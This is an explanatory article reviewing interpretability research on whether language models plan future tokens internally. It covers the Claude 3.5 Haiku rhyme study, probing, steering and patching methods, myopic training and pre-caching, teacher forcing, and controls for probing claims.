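# Evidence that language models plan ahead for future tokens

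## What does it mean for a language model to plan ahead?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a comma or a line break. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it, and starts again. This procedure doesn't require the model to determine how a sentence will end before it gets there. Yet in some models and on some tasks, researchers have found traces of a word in the model's internal numbers well before the model writes it. They often call this planning, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

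The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a carrot. "Rabbit" does both, and the words before it lead up to it, since little besides an animal or a person would fit after "like a starving".

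A model could write this line in two ways, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls improvisation and planning. A model that improvises chooses "His", "hunger" and "was" because each is a likely next token, and deals with the rhyme only at the last position, when it needs a word that fits both the rhyme and the meaning. A model that plans represents "rabbit" from the start and writes the words before it so that the line can end there. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for lay readers, the researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model did not plan, but found evidence that it did.

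Both procedures can produce exactly the same line, and a good improviser with a large stock of rhymes will seldom get stuck. The couplet alone therefore doesn't show which procedure the model used. Telling them apart requires looking at what the model computes before it reaches the rhyme.

### How something stored at the line break can reach the rhyme

Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer works by addition, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. Leaving aside some rescaling, if *h* is the hidden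 state that enters a layer, the one that leaves it is

*h* + (what attention adds) + (what the feed-forward network adds).

The feed-forward network treats each position separately. It can transform the information already at the line break, for example, but it cannot bring in information from other positions. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, called a key, at each position it may read from. The better the query and key match, the higher the weight. The layer then collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds it to the hidden state. In models that write text, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains, so information only travels forwards along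 the text.

In the couplet, the model computes the hidden states at the line break before any word of the second line exists, and later tokens can't change them because no position can read a later one. Nainani and colleagues count six tokens from the line break to the point at which the model predicts "rabbit", and at each of them attention can read the states at the break. However, something that layer 20 writes at the line break can reach later positions only from layer 21 upwards, because each layer reads the output of the layer below it. A planning site, the place where a planned word or rhyme is represented and from which it affects later tokens, is therefore a position together with a layer.

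After writing "starving", the model can also find a rhyme by skipping the line break and attending directly to "grab it" in the first line, where information about its sound is still available. A model can therefore rhyme without having stored anything about the rhyme in advance, so a correct rhyme is no evidence that it did.

### Reading the hidden states

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely represent concepts a person would recognise, and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary model to separate the concepts. One kind, the transcoder, learns to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from its input, using an intermediate list of numbers that are nearly all zero on any given text. Each entry in the list corresponds to a feature, a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to be active for one recognisable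 concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. If these are all about rabbits, they call it a "rabbit" feature. The auxiliary model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

An active "rabbit" feature at the line break shows that the model represents something to do with rabbits there, but not whether that representation is a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for such features in the open model family Qwen-3 and reports that they appear simply to represent the word, in planning contexts and elsewhere. A missing feature is even harder to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind these methods, notes that they assume the auxiliary model captures every feature that matters causally. If the auxiliary model misses a feature, a researcher may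 wrongly conclude that it was not there.

A more direct way to read hidden states is with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover one given piece of information from them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete 1,200 couplets and recorded the hidden states. They used 1,000 of the couplets to train probes that predict the final word of the second line, and tested them on the remaining 200. Each probe multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*, adds a vector *b*, and turns the result into probabilities, softmax(*Wh* + *b*). If a probe predicts well from hidden states at the line break, those states contain information about the coming rhyme that a simple calculation can extract.

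A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. Ma and Rui explain that, in their own case, attention at the line break may copy some information from the first line's rhyme word without any later computation using it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably decode many of its future tokens, yet the task involves no planning. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which other methods must then test. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe's poor performance does not prove the information is absent either, since the model may hold it in a form that the particular probe cannot extract.

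### Changing the hidden states

The remaining methods interfere with the model while it runs. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a hidden state, or subtract it, and observe how the text changes. The hidden state *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α is the strength. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) average the hidden states at the same place in many first lines that rhyme with "sick", do the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and subtract one average from the other. They then multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token of a new prompt, such as the line break. If the second line now tends to end in a rhyme for "pain", something at that token influences a word several tokens later, which a probe cannot show.

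A weakness of steering is that the researcher chooses the intervention, and a strong enough one can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The model's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. When steering reduced the output to nonsense, Nainani and colleagues put the case in a separate category, "can't say", rather than counting it as evidence of a plan. Even when steering succeeds cleanly, the direction that shifts behaviour may be only one of several ways in which the model represents the same thing, as Barez and colleagues note about steering in general.

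Activation patching uses a real hidden state from another run of the same model rather than a constructed vector. Ma and Rui start from a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", which the model might follow with a line ending in "night". They run the model separately on a first line with a different rhyme, copy the hidden state at one position and layer, and substitute it at the corresponding position and layer in the "fright" run. Then they let the model write the second line and count how often it uses the other rhyme. They repeat this layer by layer, at the last word of the first line and at the line break, to find where the swap changes the rhyme.

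Patching is probably the best tool for finding where a model holds a rhyme, but it is imprecise. Replacing a whole hidden state transfers everything in the new one, including what the other line was about. Counting rhymes also cannot show whether the patch carried a particular word or only a sound. *Position* adds that patching assumes the swap does not activate a parallel pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. A null result is also hard to interpret, because models often hold the same information in more than one place. If changing one copy has no effect, the model may have used another.

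### Forward and backward planning

Even if an intervention at the line break changes the last word of the line, that is only part of what most people would mean by planning. Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts. Forward planning requires that the model have an internal representation of a later word, or of a concept, that causes it to write that word more than one token later. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context that the word fits. They use the term "latent planning" only when both conditions are met.

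Their example of forward without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". By the time the model has processed "Texas", it may already hold a representation of "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, the model would meet the condition for forward planning. But it needs no plan to write the "is" in between, which is easy to predict from "The capital of Texas" without knowing the capital's name. The model would have retrieved "Austin" early and stored it until it was needed.

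In the couplet, the words between the line break and the rhyme are more informative. "His hunger was like a starving" makes sense before "rabbit" but not before "habit", although both words rhyme with "grab it". If the representation of "rabbit" at the line break helps cause the model to write "like", the model is also planning backwards, but not if it would have written "like" anyway and "rabbit" happened to fit. Researchers can test this by changing the planned word and checking whether the middle of the line changes as well as its end.

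Other definitions of planning differ slightly, which matters when results seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later word, and the property can be as loose as belonging to the "-ight" rhymes. They call planning *successful* only if it also meets the causal requirement and the words in between make the goal more likely. They also distinguish implicit plans, which exist only in the hidden states, from explicit plans that a model writes out, such as an outline drafted before answering. The disputes about couplets concern implicit plans.

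Nainani and colleagues use a single test for planning. They suppress a feature that points to a later word and let the model continue writing. They call it planning only if the next token changes, at least one more token before the later word changes, and the later word disappears. A feature for "Austin" would fail this test if the model still wrote "is" next. The test is strict and could miss a plan that doesn't change the next token. For example, a line about hunger might begin with "His" whichever rhyme the model had planned.

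Even in backward planning, the represented word may be a forecast that the model never uses, a forecast that also shapes the words before it, or a standard against which the model compares candidate words to pick one. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, and the experiments all test how far along this scale language models go.

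## Why would training on the next token prepare a model for later ones?

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token at each position in existing text. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows. This loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts later tokens, so it may seem odd that a hidden state at a line break would contain a rhyme six tokens away.

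But training doesn't minimise these losses one at a time. It minimises their sum over a whole stretch of text,

*L* = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ,

where *L*ᵢ is the loss at position *i*. Because attention lets later positions read earlier hidden states, whatever the model computes at position *i* can affect the losses that come after it as well as its own.

### Splitting the gradient

To improve the weights, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives for each weight how much *L* would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers *L*. To separate the influence of the next token from that of later ones, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. The gradient for the copy at position *i* is then

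∂*L*/∂θᵢ = ∂*L*ᵢ/∂θᵢ + (∂*L*ᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂*L*ₙ/∂θᵢ).

The first term improves the prediction of the next token. The terms in brackets improve later predictions by changing the information from position *i* that later positions use. Losses before position *i* don't contribute, since earlier positions can't use information from later ones. In a real model, all the copies are the same weights, so training sums these gradients over all positions.

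Suppose the training text included the couplet about the carrot, and *i* were the line break. The first term concerns "His", and one of the terms in brackets concerns "rabbit". If information about "rabbit" in the hidden state at the line break would help the model predict that word six tokens later, the "rabbit" term pushes the weights towards storing that information there, even if it doesn't help predict "His".

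Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. The model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. Under their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be what later positions need. The model would then store information useful for later tokens even if the losses on those tokens had no influence on what it stored.

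Breadcrumbs are compatible with planning, though. The pseudonymous writer janus (2023) points out in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that predicting a good chess player's next move probably involves working out the opponent's reply. Thinking ahead can therefore lower the loss on the next token. Similarly, a poet who has settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme chooses the preceding words to suit it, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can predict those words a little better. The first term of the gradient could therefore teach backward planning by itself.

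### Training without the later terms

To measure how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues trained models with the bracketed terms removed, which they call myopic training. A later position in a myopic model can still learn to read earlier hidden states, but its loss no longer influences how the model computes them. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an ordinary model can reach. The researchers estimate it by training one model of each kind and subtracting the ordinary model's loss from the myopic model's. A large gap means that pre-caching helps on the task, and a small gap supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

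They first built an artificial task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number *x*ₙ and the result of a weighted coin flip *z*ₙ, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ.

When the coin shows 0, the model only has to copy the current number, but when it shows 1, the model has to add up the sines for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this if its first layer computes sin(10*x*ₙ) at every position, since the second layer then only needs to add ten stored values. Without those stored values, the model would have to compute ten sines at once in a single layer. The current number's sine is never part of the current answer, so computing it is purely pre-caching.

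Ordinary two-layer models reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on *p* (Wu and colleagues divide the loss by *p* to make the settings comparable). The myopic models reached losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always answers zero would score 1.26. Linear probes found sin(10*x*ₙ) in the ordinary models' hidden states after the first layer. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because *x*ₙ has almost no linear correlation with sin(10*x*ₙ) here. The ordinary model pre-cached even at *p* = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never used in any answer.

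Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on ten million products. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%. They also tested numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten digits. Predicting another zero takes almost no computation, so the model can compute something else at those positions. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, solving 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers, while the myopic model's accuracy on the same products fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model had learned to do nothing useful during the zeros, and that the longer input only made the relevant digits harder to find.

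Models trained on ordinary text showed much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens, and the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. The gap of 0.12 means the ordinary model typically gave the right token about 13% more probability. A model that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there was little earlier text to read, and then fell behind.

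Preparing for later tokens also made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. The researchers trained another model purely on next-token prediction and let it read past hidden states from the trained ordinary model, so it did not have to prepare for later tokens itself. It scored 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model.

These 2024 findings are about a very small model, and results differ somewhat in larger ones. Wu and colleagues continued training models from the open Pythia family, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. janus had reported the same trend a year earlier from informal runs between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but gave no figures and warned readers not to treat them as strong evidence. In the Pythia comparison, the myopic versions started from models that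 had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from the switch to myopic training. Hanna and Ameisen have since found that planning becomes more reliable with size in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they examined finished models and didn't vary the training.

### Features that appear early because positions share weights

There is a third way for a feature to appear before the model needs it. Every position uses the same weights, so if a feature helps predict the next token at one position, the weights that compute it there will tend to compute it elsewhere too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They pick one hidden state and divide the gradient of the whole loss into three parts:

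∇*L* = ∇*L*(direct) + ∇*L*(pre-cached) + ∇*L*(shared).

The direct part of the gradient comes from the next token's loss through the chosen hidden state, and the pre-cached part comes from later tokens' losses through the same state. The shared part comes from all paths that bypass that state but still change the weights that produce it.

One of their toy tasks shows that some skills depend on pre-caching. The input begins with random tokens and continues with the token that most often followed "A" among them. A two-layer model can solve this if its first layer marks each token that comes right after an "A", but these marks don't help it predict the random tokens themselves. Models under myopic training failed to learn the task, whether or not they shared weights across positions.

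In a more realistic case, sharing seems to have mattered more. Rofin and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and studied how it learned to represent squares that were irrelevant to the next move. They estimated how much each part of the gradient contributed to these features. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part, while the interval for the direct part included zero.

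Myopic training still shares weights across positions, so the myopia gap does not separate the benefits of sharing from those of breadcrumbs. Sharing also suggests a fairly mundane explanation for a rhyme represented at a line break. The weights that find rhymes at the end of a line, where the model needs them, may also produce them a few tokens early. Later positions could still use those rhymes.

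### Why teacher forcing works against planning

The later losses encourage preparation, but the way a model receives text during pretraining weakens this effect. At every position, the training program supplies the true text so far instead of the model's own output, a practice called teacher forcing, and the model only has to predict one more token. Even if the model hasn't prepared for "rabbit", it still receives "His hunger was like a starving", and the next word isn't hard to guess from that.

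Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can prevent a model from learning to plan at all. They distinguish this from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, for example, a 200-token text has roughly an 87% chance of containing at least one error. But a model that makes such errors may still have learned a good plan and failed to carry it out.

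Their test is a puzzle about a star-shaped graph. Several paths lead outwards from a central start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has just one connection leading further out. A model could find the right first step by tracing the path back from the goal before writing anything.

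Under teacher forcing, the model can predict the rest of the path more easily. To predict the third node, it can look up the second, which the training text supplies, and copy whatever that node connects to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, it can learn to look ahead only from predicting the first step.

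The researchers trained three models on 200,000 such puzzles: a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. All three learned the training puzzles perfectly for graphs with up to ten paths. On new puzzles of the same shape, they did no better than guessing, with 48.5% to 49.8% correct for two short paths and 19.1% to 20.2% for five. When given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end at least 95.9% of the time, wherever it led, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

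All three models solved at least 99% of the five-path puzzles when they had to write the same path backwards from the goal, so the puzzle isn't hard in itself. GPT-2 Large also solved several kinds of graph in the original order when Bachmann and Nagarajan prevented the cheat by hiding the earlier answer tokens during training.

In terms of the gradient split, the cheat brings the later losses close to zero, and the bracketed terms shrink with them, leaving little training signal for what the model should have worked out at the start. The first step still has a loss, but it is hard to learn from. Tracing a path back takes several operations in a row, and one wrong operation makes the answer wrong, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a guess. If each of *l* operations could be any of *k* candidates, the model may have to search through *k*ˡ combinations. When Bachmann and Nagarajan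 trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, it got 18.9% right with five paths, again no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether this failure extends to everyday text generation. They suspect that models trained on novels would struggle to set up plot twists for the same reason, but they didn't test this. Their puzzle is an extreme case, since the cheat predicts every token after the first step perfectly. In ordinary text, the preceding words seldom determine the next one so completely, so some of the later loss remains, and a model can still reduce it by preparing earlier. The small but positive myopia gap in GPT-2 is consistent with this.

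### Learning from the model's own text

Teacher forcing also means that a model's predictions during pretraining don't affect what comes next, because the text already exists. janus calls this training consequence-blind. It rewards the model for predicting text by authors who planned their sentences, but not for choosing words that make its own later text better.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes a whole answer itself, and the training program rewards it according to the result. If the model starts a line that can't end in a rhyme, no training text corrects the line, and the model gets a lower reward. A reader commenting under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes a related argument, without experimental evidence, about o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. Each token o1 writes becomes input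 for its later computation, so rewarding the outcome should make the model take more account of how its words affect what follows.

Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that reinforcement learning would help, because it still updates the model by teacher forcing, but on answers the model wrote itself. A model that can't plan may also almost never produce a well-planned answer to reward. That isn't a problem in their own puzzle, where guessing finds the right one of five paths a fifth of the time. But rewarding those lucky answers would mostly show the model which first step was correct, and GPT-2 Large learned nothing from that information when given it directly.

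Reinforcement learning could help more if the model is allowed to write notes before it answers, since it could then write out the path backward from the goal. But a written plan wouldn't show that the model had learned to hold one in its hidden states.

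## How much of the coming text can be read from hidden states, and what does that prove?

Training somewhat favors storing information about later tokens, but that doesn't show how much a trained model stores. To find out, researchers have tried to predict future text from hidden states alone. They can recover a good deal, including the token after next and the rough length of a whole answer. Some of them call this planning, but most of these results could also come from a model that doesn't plan.

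### The token after next

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model should continue with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and Pal and colleagues asked whether that state also contains "York".

They looked for it in two ways. First, they trained a linear map on 100,000 tokens of text to predict a later token from a hidden state. Second, they used a form of activation patching to transplant the hidden state at "in", copying it over the one at the last token of a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", in the same layer. Nothing in the generic prompt suggests New York, so if GPT-J then tends to write about it, the transplanted state must be responsible. In a refined version, they replaced the generic prompt with ten trained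 vectors, tuned to make the transplanted run match GPT-J's original predictions as closely as possible.

The trained prompt worked best, predicting the token after next with more than 48% accuracy at its best layer, in the middle of the network. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%. These percentages measure agreement with GPT-J's own top choice, correct or not. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably skews the sample toward predictable text. Accuracy was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where it gave more than 90%.

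The simpler methods did much worse at the same layer. Judging by the separate figures for short and long tokens, the linear maps got about 25% right and the handwritten prompts about 20%. Part of the gap may come from extra input. According to the formulas in *Future Lens*, the transplanted run also receives the tokens in between, so GPT-J has the word "New" in its input when it predicts "York". The linear maps receive only the hidden state. Running the trained prompt with "New" but without the transplant would show how much that word helps.

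Even a perfect score here would be weak evidence of planning, because the model may have retrieved "York" early, as with "Austin" in the earlier example. Multi-token names were no easier to predict than other text, at 44%, so the effect isn't limited to names. But text is full of other phrases whose words usually appear together, and the model could retrieve those early too. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues never call their result planning.

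### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs from a model's hidden states at the blank line before each one. They used up to a million texts written by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One method transplants the hidden states into a copy of the model that has no other context and lets it write. The other uses a linear map to turn the states into a vector that summarises the coming paragraph. SONAR, a separate system that converts text to vectors and back, then turns that vector into words.

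The researchers scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the original paragraph, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together.

| What the reconstruction had to go on | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, by transplant | 0.43 |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Hidden states, by linear map | 0.55 |
| The prompt and all earlier text | 0.82 |

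On this measure, the hidden states are about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. What can be recovered from them is mostly the paragraph's subject. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's reconstructions to be in the same field as the original or a related one, compared with 4% of those generated with no information about the paragraph. Only 3% of the linear map's reconstructions matched the original in details and some supporting facts, compared with 15% of the transplants. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the whole text from the state just after the prompt, they again recovered the subject fairly often but little else.

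The last row of the table matters most for the question of planning. The preceding text predicts the next paragraph much better than the hidden states do. The writing prompts also listed topics to cover, so a hidden state that carried only the next topic on the list could score quite well. The baselines with nothing or five tokens weren't given the prompt, so they can't rule this out. The transplant shows that the model can use the stored information when it has no other source, but in an ordinary run it can use the prompt instead.

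Pochinkov and colleagues say a model is planning if information about its text can be decoded before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there.

### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, went further and argued that a model plans parts of its entire answer as soon as it has read the prompt. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families), along with the base versions from before chat training. Their probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, predicted six properties of the answer:

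- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal the model introduces into a story
- which option it picks in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its stance on a factual claim matches the truth.

The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and less strongly for the base models. On the other four properties, the probes scored above chance for both kinds of model. Chance is 25% for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the rest. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately for length and steps. Within each model family, probes were more accurate on larger models. The probes also predicted answer length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

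Dong and colleagues say that any non-trivial prediction of this kind shows "response planning". But beating chance is weak evidence of planning when the prompt makes the answer easy to guess. One of their questions asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and offers "populated areas" as an option. Anyone who reads the question can guess the model's choice without seeing its hidden states. They also added hidden states from partway through answers, several tokens before the animal or option appeared, when the model's own explanation might already have revealed the choice.

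### A predictable future without a plan

There is a general reason why predictions from the prompt prove so little. Call the prompt *X*, the hidden states at its end *H*, and the answer *Y*. The model computes *H* from *X* and nothing else, so

*I*(*H*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The hidden states therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the prompt does. They can only hold it in a form that is easier to extract. Dong and colleagues also had the models pick the most probable token every time, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt. In principle, someone with the prompt and the weights could work out every word in advance, whether or not the model plans.

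In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested a real task similar to that of Hanna and Ameisen's imaginary model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6. They asked models to count down from a given number to zero. From the last hidden state of the prompt, a linear probe predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answer with an average error of about 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. But a model can count down without planning ahead, by subtracting one each time and stopping at zero. Because the prompt contains the starting number, the probe could predict the length just by learning to read that number from the hidden state.

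A separate system can also predict how long a model's answer will be. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) describes a scheduling system that does this from the prompt alone, using a predictor based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The predictor has only learned that some requests tend to get longer answers than others, and it has no access to the other model's plans.

Hidden states may also contain information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in an appendix, using one of Dong and colleagues' tasks. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. As in the original study, probes could often predict from hidden states at the end of the prompt which of four animals would appear. The probes' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B.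 It came close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and stayed below 0.5 for other Qwen-3 models.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the hidden states from every layer at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first. If those states had determined the animal, the model should now write the other one. In every model they patched, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal stayed the same in more than 70%. The swap worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only model in the test that Dong and colleagues had also used, than in the Qwen models.

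This is good evidence that the information at that token doesn't usually decide the animal, but it doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still attend to the rest of the first prompt. If the story opens by a pond, the model could choose a duck again based on the opening sentence, even if a probe had also found traces of the duck at the last token. A plan with copies at several tokens would also survive the swap. Hanna and Ameisen also think planning is unlikely here because the words before the animal rarely prepare for it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

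Dong and colleagues had left the causal question open in their own paper, listing it as a primary challenge for future research.

There is some causal evidence for response length. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Linear probes on the hidden states just before the reasoning began predicted its length with a correlation above 0.8. The researchers then computed a steering direction, the average hidden state for harder mathematics questions minus the average for the easiest ones. Subtracting this direction from the models' hidden states shortened the reasoning and usually reduced accuracy somewhat, while the final answer stayed about as long as before.

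Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan in advance how much to reason. But they derived their direction by contrasting easy and hard questions, so it may represent difficulty instead. A model that represents a question as easy will probably reason less, even if it never represents a number of tokens. They also found that the direction changes the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. This explains how the direction could affect length, but a running estimate of difficulty could change that probability in the same way.

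Merzouk and colleagues found a direction for length more directly, by training a probe on the number of tokens left. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along it on school mathematics problems, the average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. They avoid the word "plan" because steering doesn't show that the model uses the estimate when it isn't steered. They also didn't steer along random directions, so they can't tell whether the effect is specific to this direction.

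### Controls for a probing claim

Because the prompt can reveal so much, a probe's score needs to be compared with predictions made from the prompt's text alone. Merzouk and colleagues did this on the same mathematics problems. Guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A simple statistical model that used only the prompt's length and its words, weighted by distinctiveness, reduced the error to 50.5, and the probe on the hidden states reduced it to 42.3. The simple model therefore achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

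How much hidden states improve a prediction depends on the property being predicted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's answer will be correct, which is also one of the six properties in Dong and colleagues' study. It reports that hidden states add about three percentage points or less over the best prompt-based predictor, which is within the noise. They add 7.4 points over a word-based baseline when the task is to predict whether the model will decline to answer or make something up. *Why2Speak* (2026) applies the same kind of test to models that decide whether to intervene. Probes do only modestly better than the text baseline before the models reason in writing, but much better afterwards. Much of what looks like an early decision may therefore be a predictable feature of the input.

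A probe on hidden states can outperform a word-count baseline without detecting a plan. Hidden states carry more information about a question than a list of its words does, and the probe may simply be detecting that the question is hard. *LEAP* (2026), a study of scheduling, points out that a hidden state reflects both the prompt and the model that will write the answer. A stricter baseline could test how much the model matters by using hidden states from a different model given the same prompt. If those predict the first model's answer equally well, the probe is probably picking up information about the question rather than a plan.

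A second problem is that a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task with arbitrary labels, such as a random number for each word in the vocabulary. The hidden states contain nothing about these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. As Barez and colleagues set out, the difference is the probe's selectivity:

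selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe predicts the coming animal 65% of the time but also gets 60% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and its 65% accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although Dong and colleagues used neural networks.

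A control task doesn't replace the prompt-only baseline. When Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the labels, their probe for the remaining length had an average error of at least 66.5 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real labels, so it clearly wasn't just memorising. But a probe that infers length from the wording of a question would also pass this test, because shuffling breaks the link between wording and length too.

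The choice of layer can also inflate a result. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the best test score, that score will tend to be high partly by chance. *Why2Speak* avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data. Hidden states from the same answer also resemble one another, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) puts all the states from one question in either the training set or the test set. This ensures that no probe is tested on an answer that was partly in its training data.

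Comparing token positions helps show when information about later text appears. Pochinkov and colleagues took hidden states from Gemma-2-9B, another open model, around the break between two paragraphs on different subjects, and transplanted them one position at a time. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, the resulting text's similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to prepare the new subject only when it reaches the break. But a state from the middle of a paragraph will naturally make the model continue that paragraph, so the method could miss a subject stored for later.

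Finding a future rhyme at a line break would be unremarkable if probes could predict a word eight tokens ahead in any text. Before probing couplets, Ma and Rui tested probes on ordinary text, where there is no obvious need to plan. In all three of their models, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no longer clearly better than that of a baseline that used only token frequencies.

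That makes it more interesting when a rhyme can be read from hidden states, but a couplet, unlike ordinary text, reveals the sound of the rhyme in its first line. A rhyme probe at the line break should therefore also have to beat a predictor given only the last word of that first line.

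## What did the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku find?

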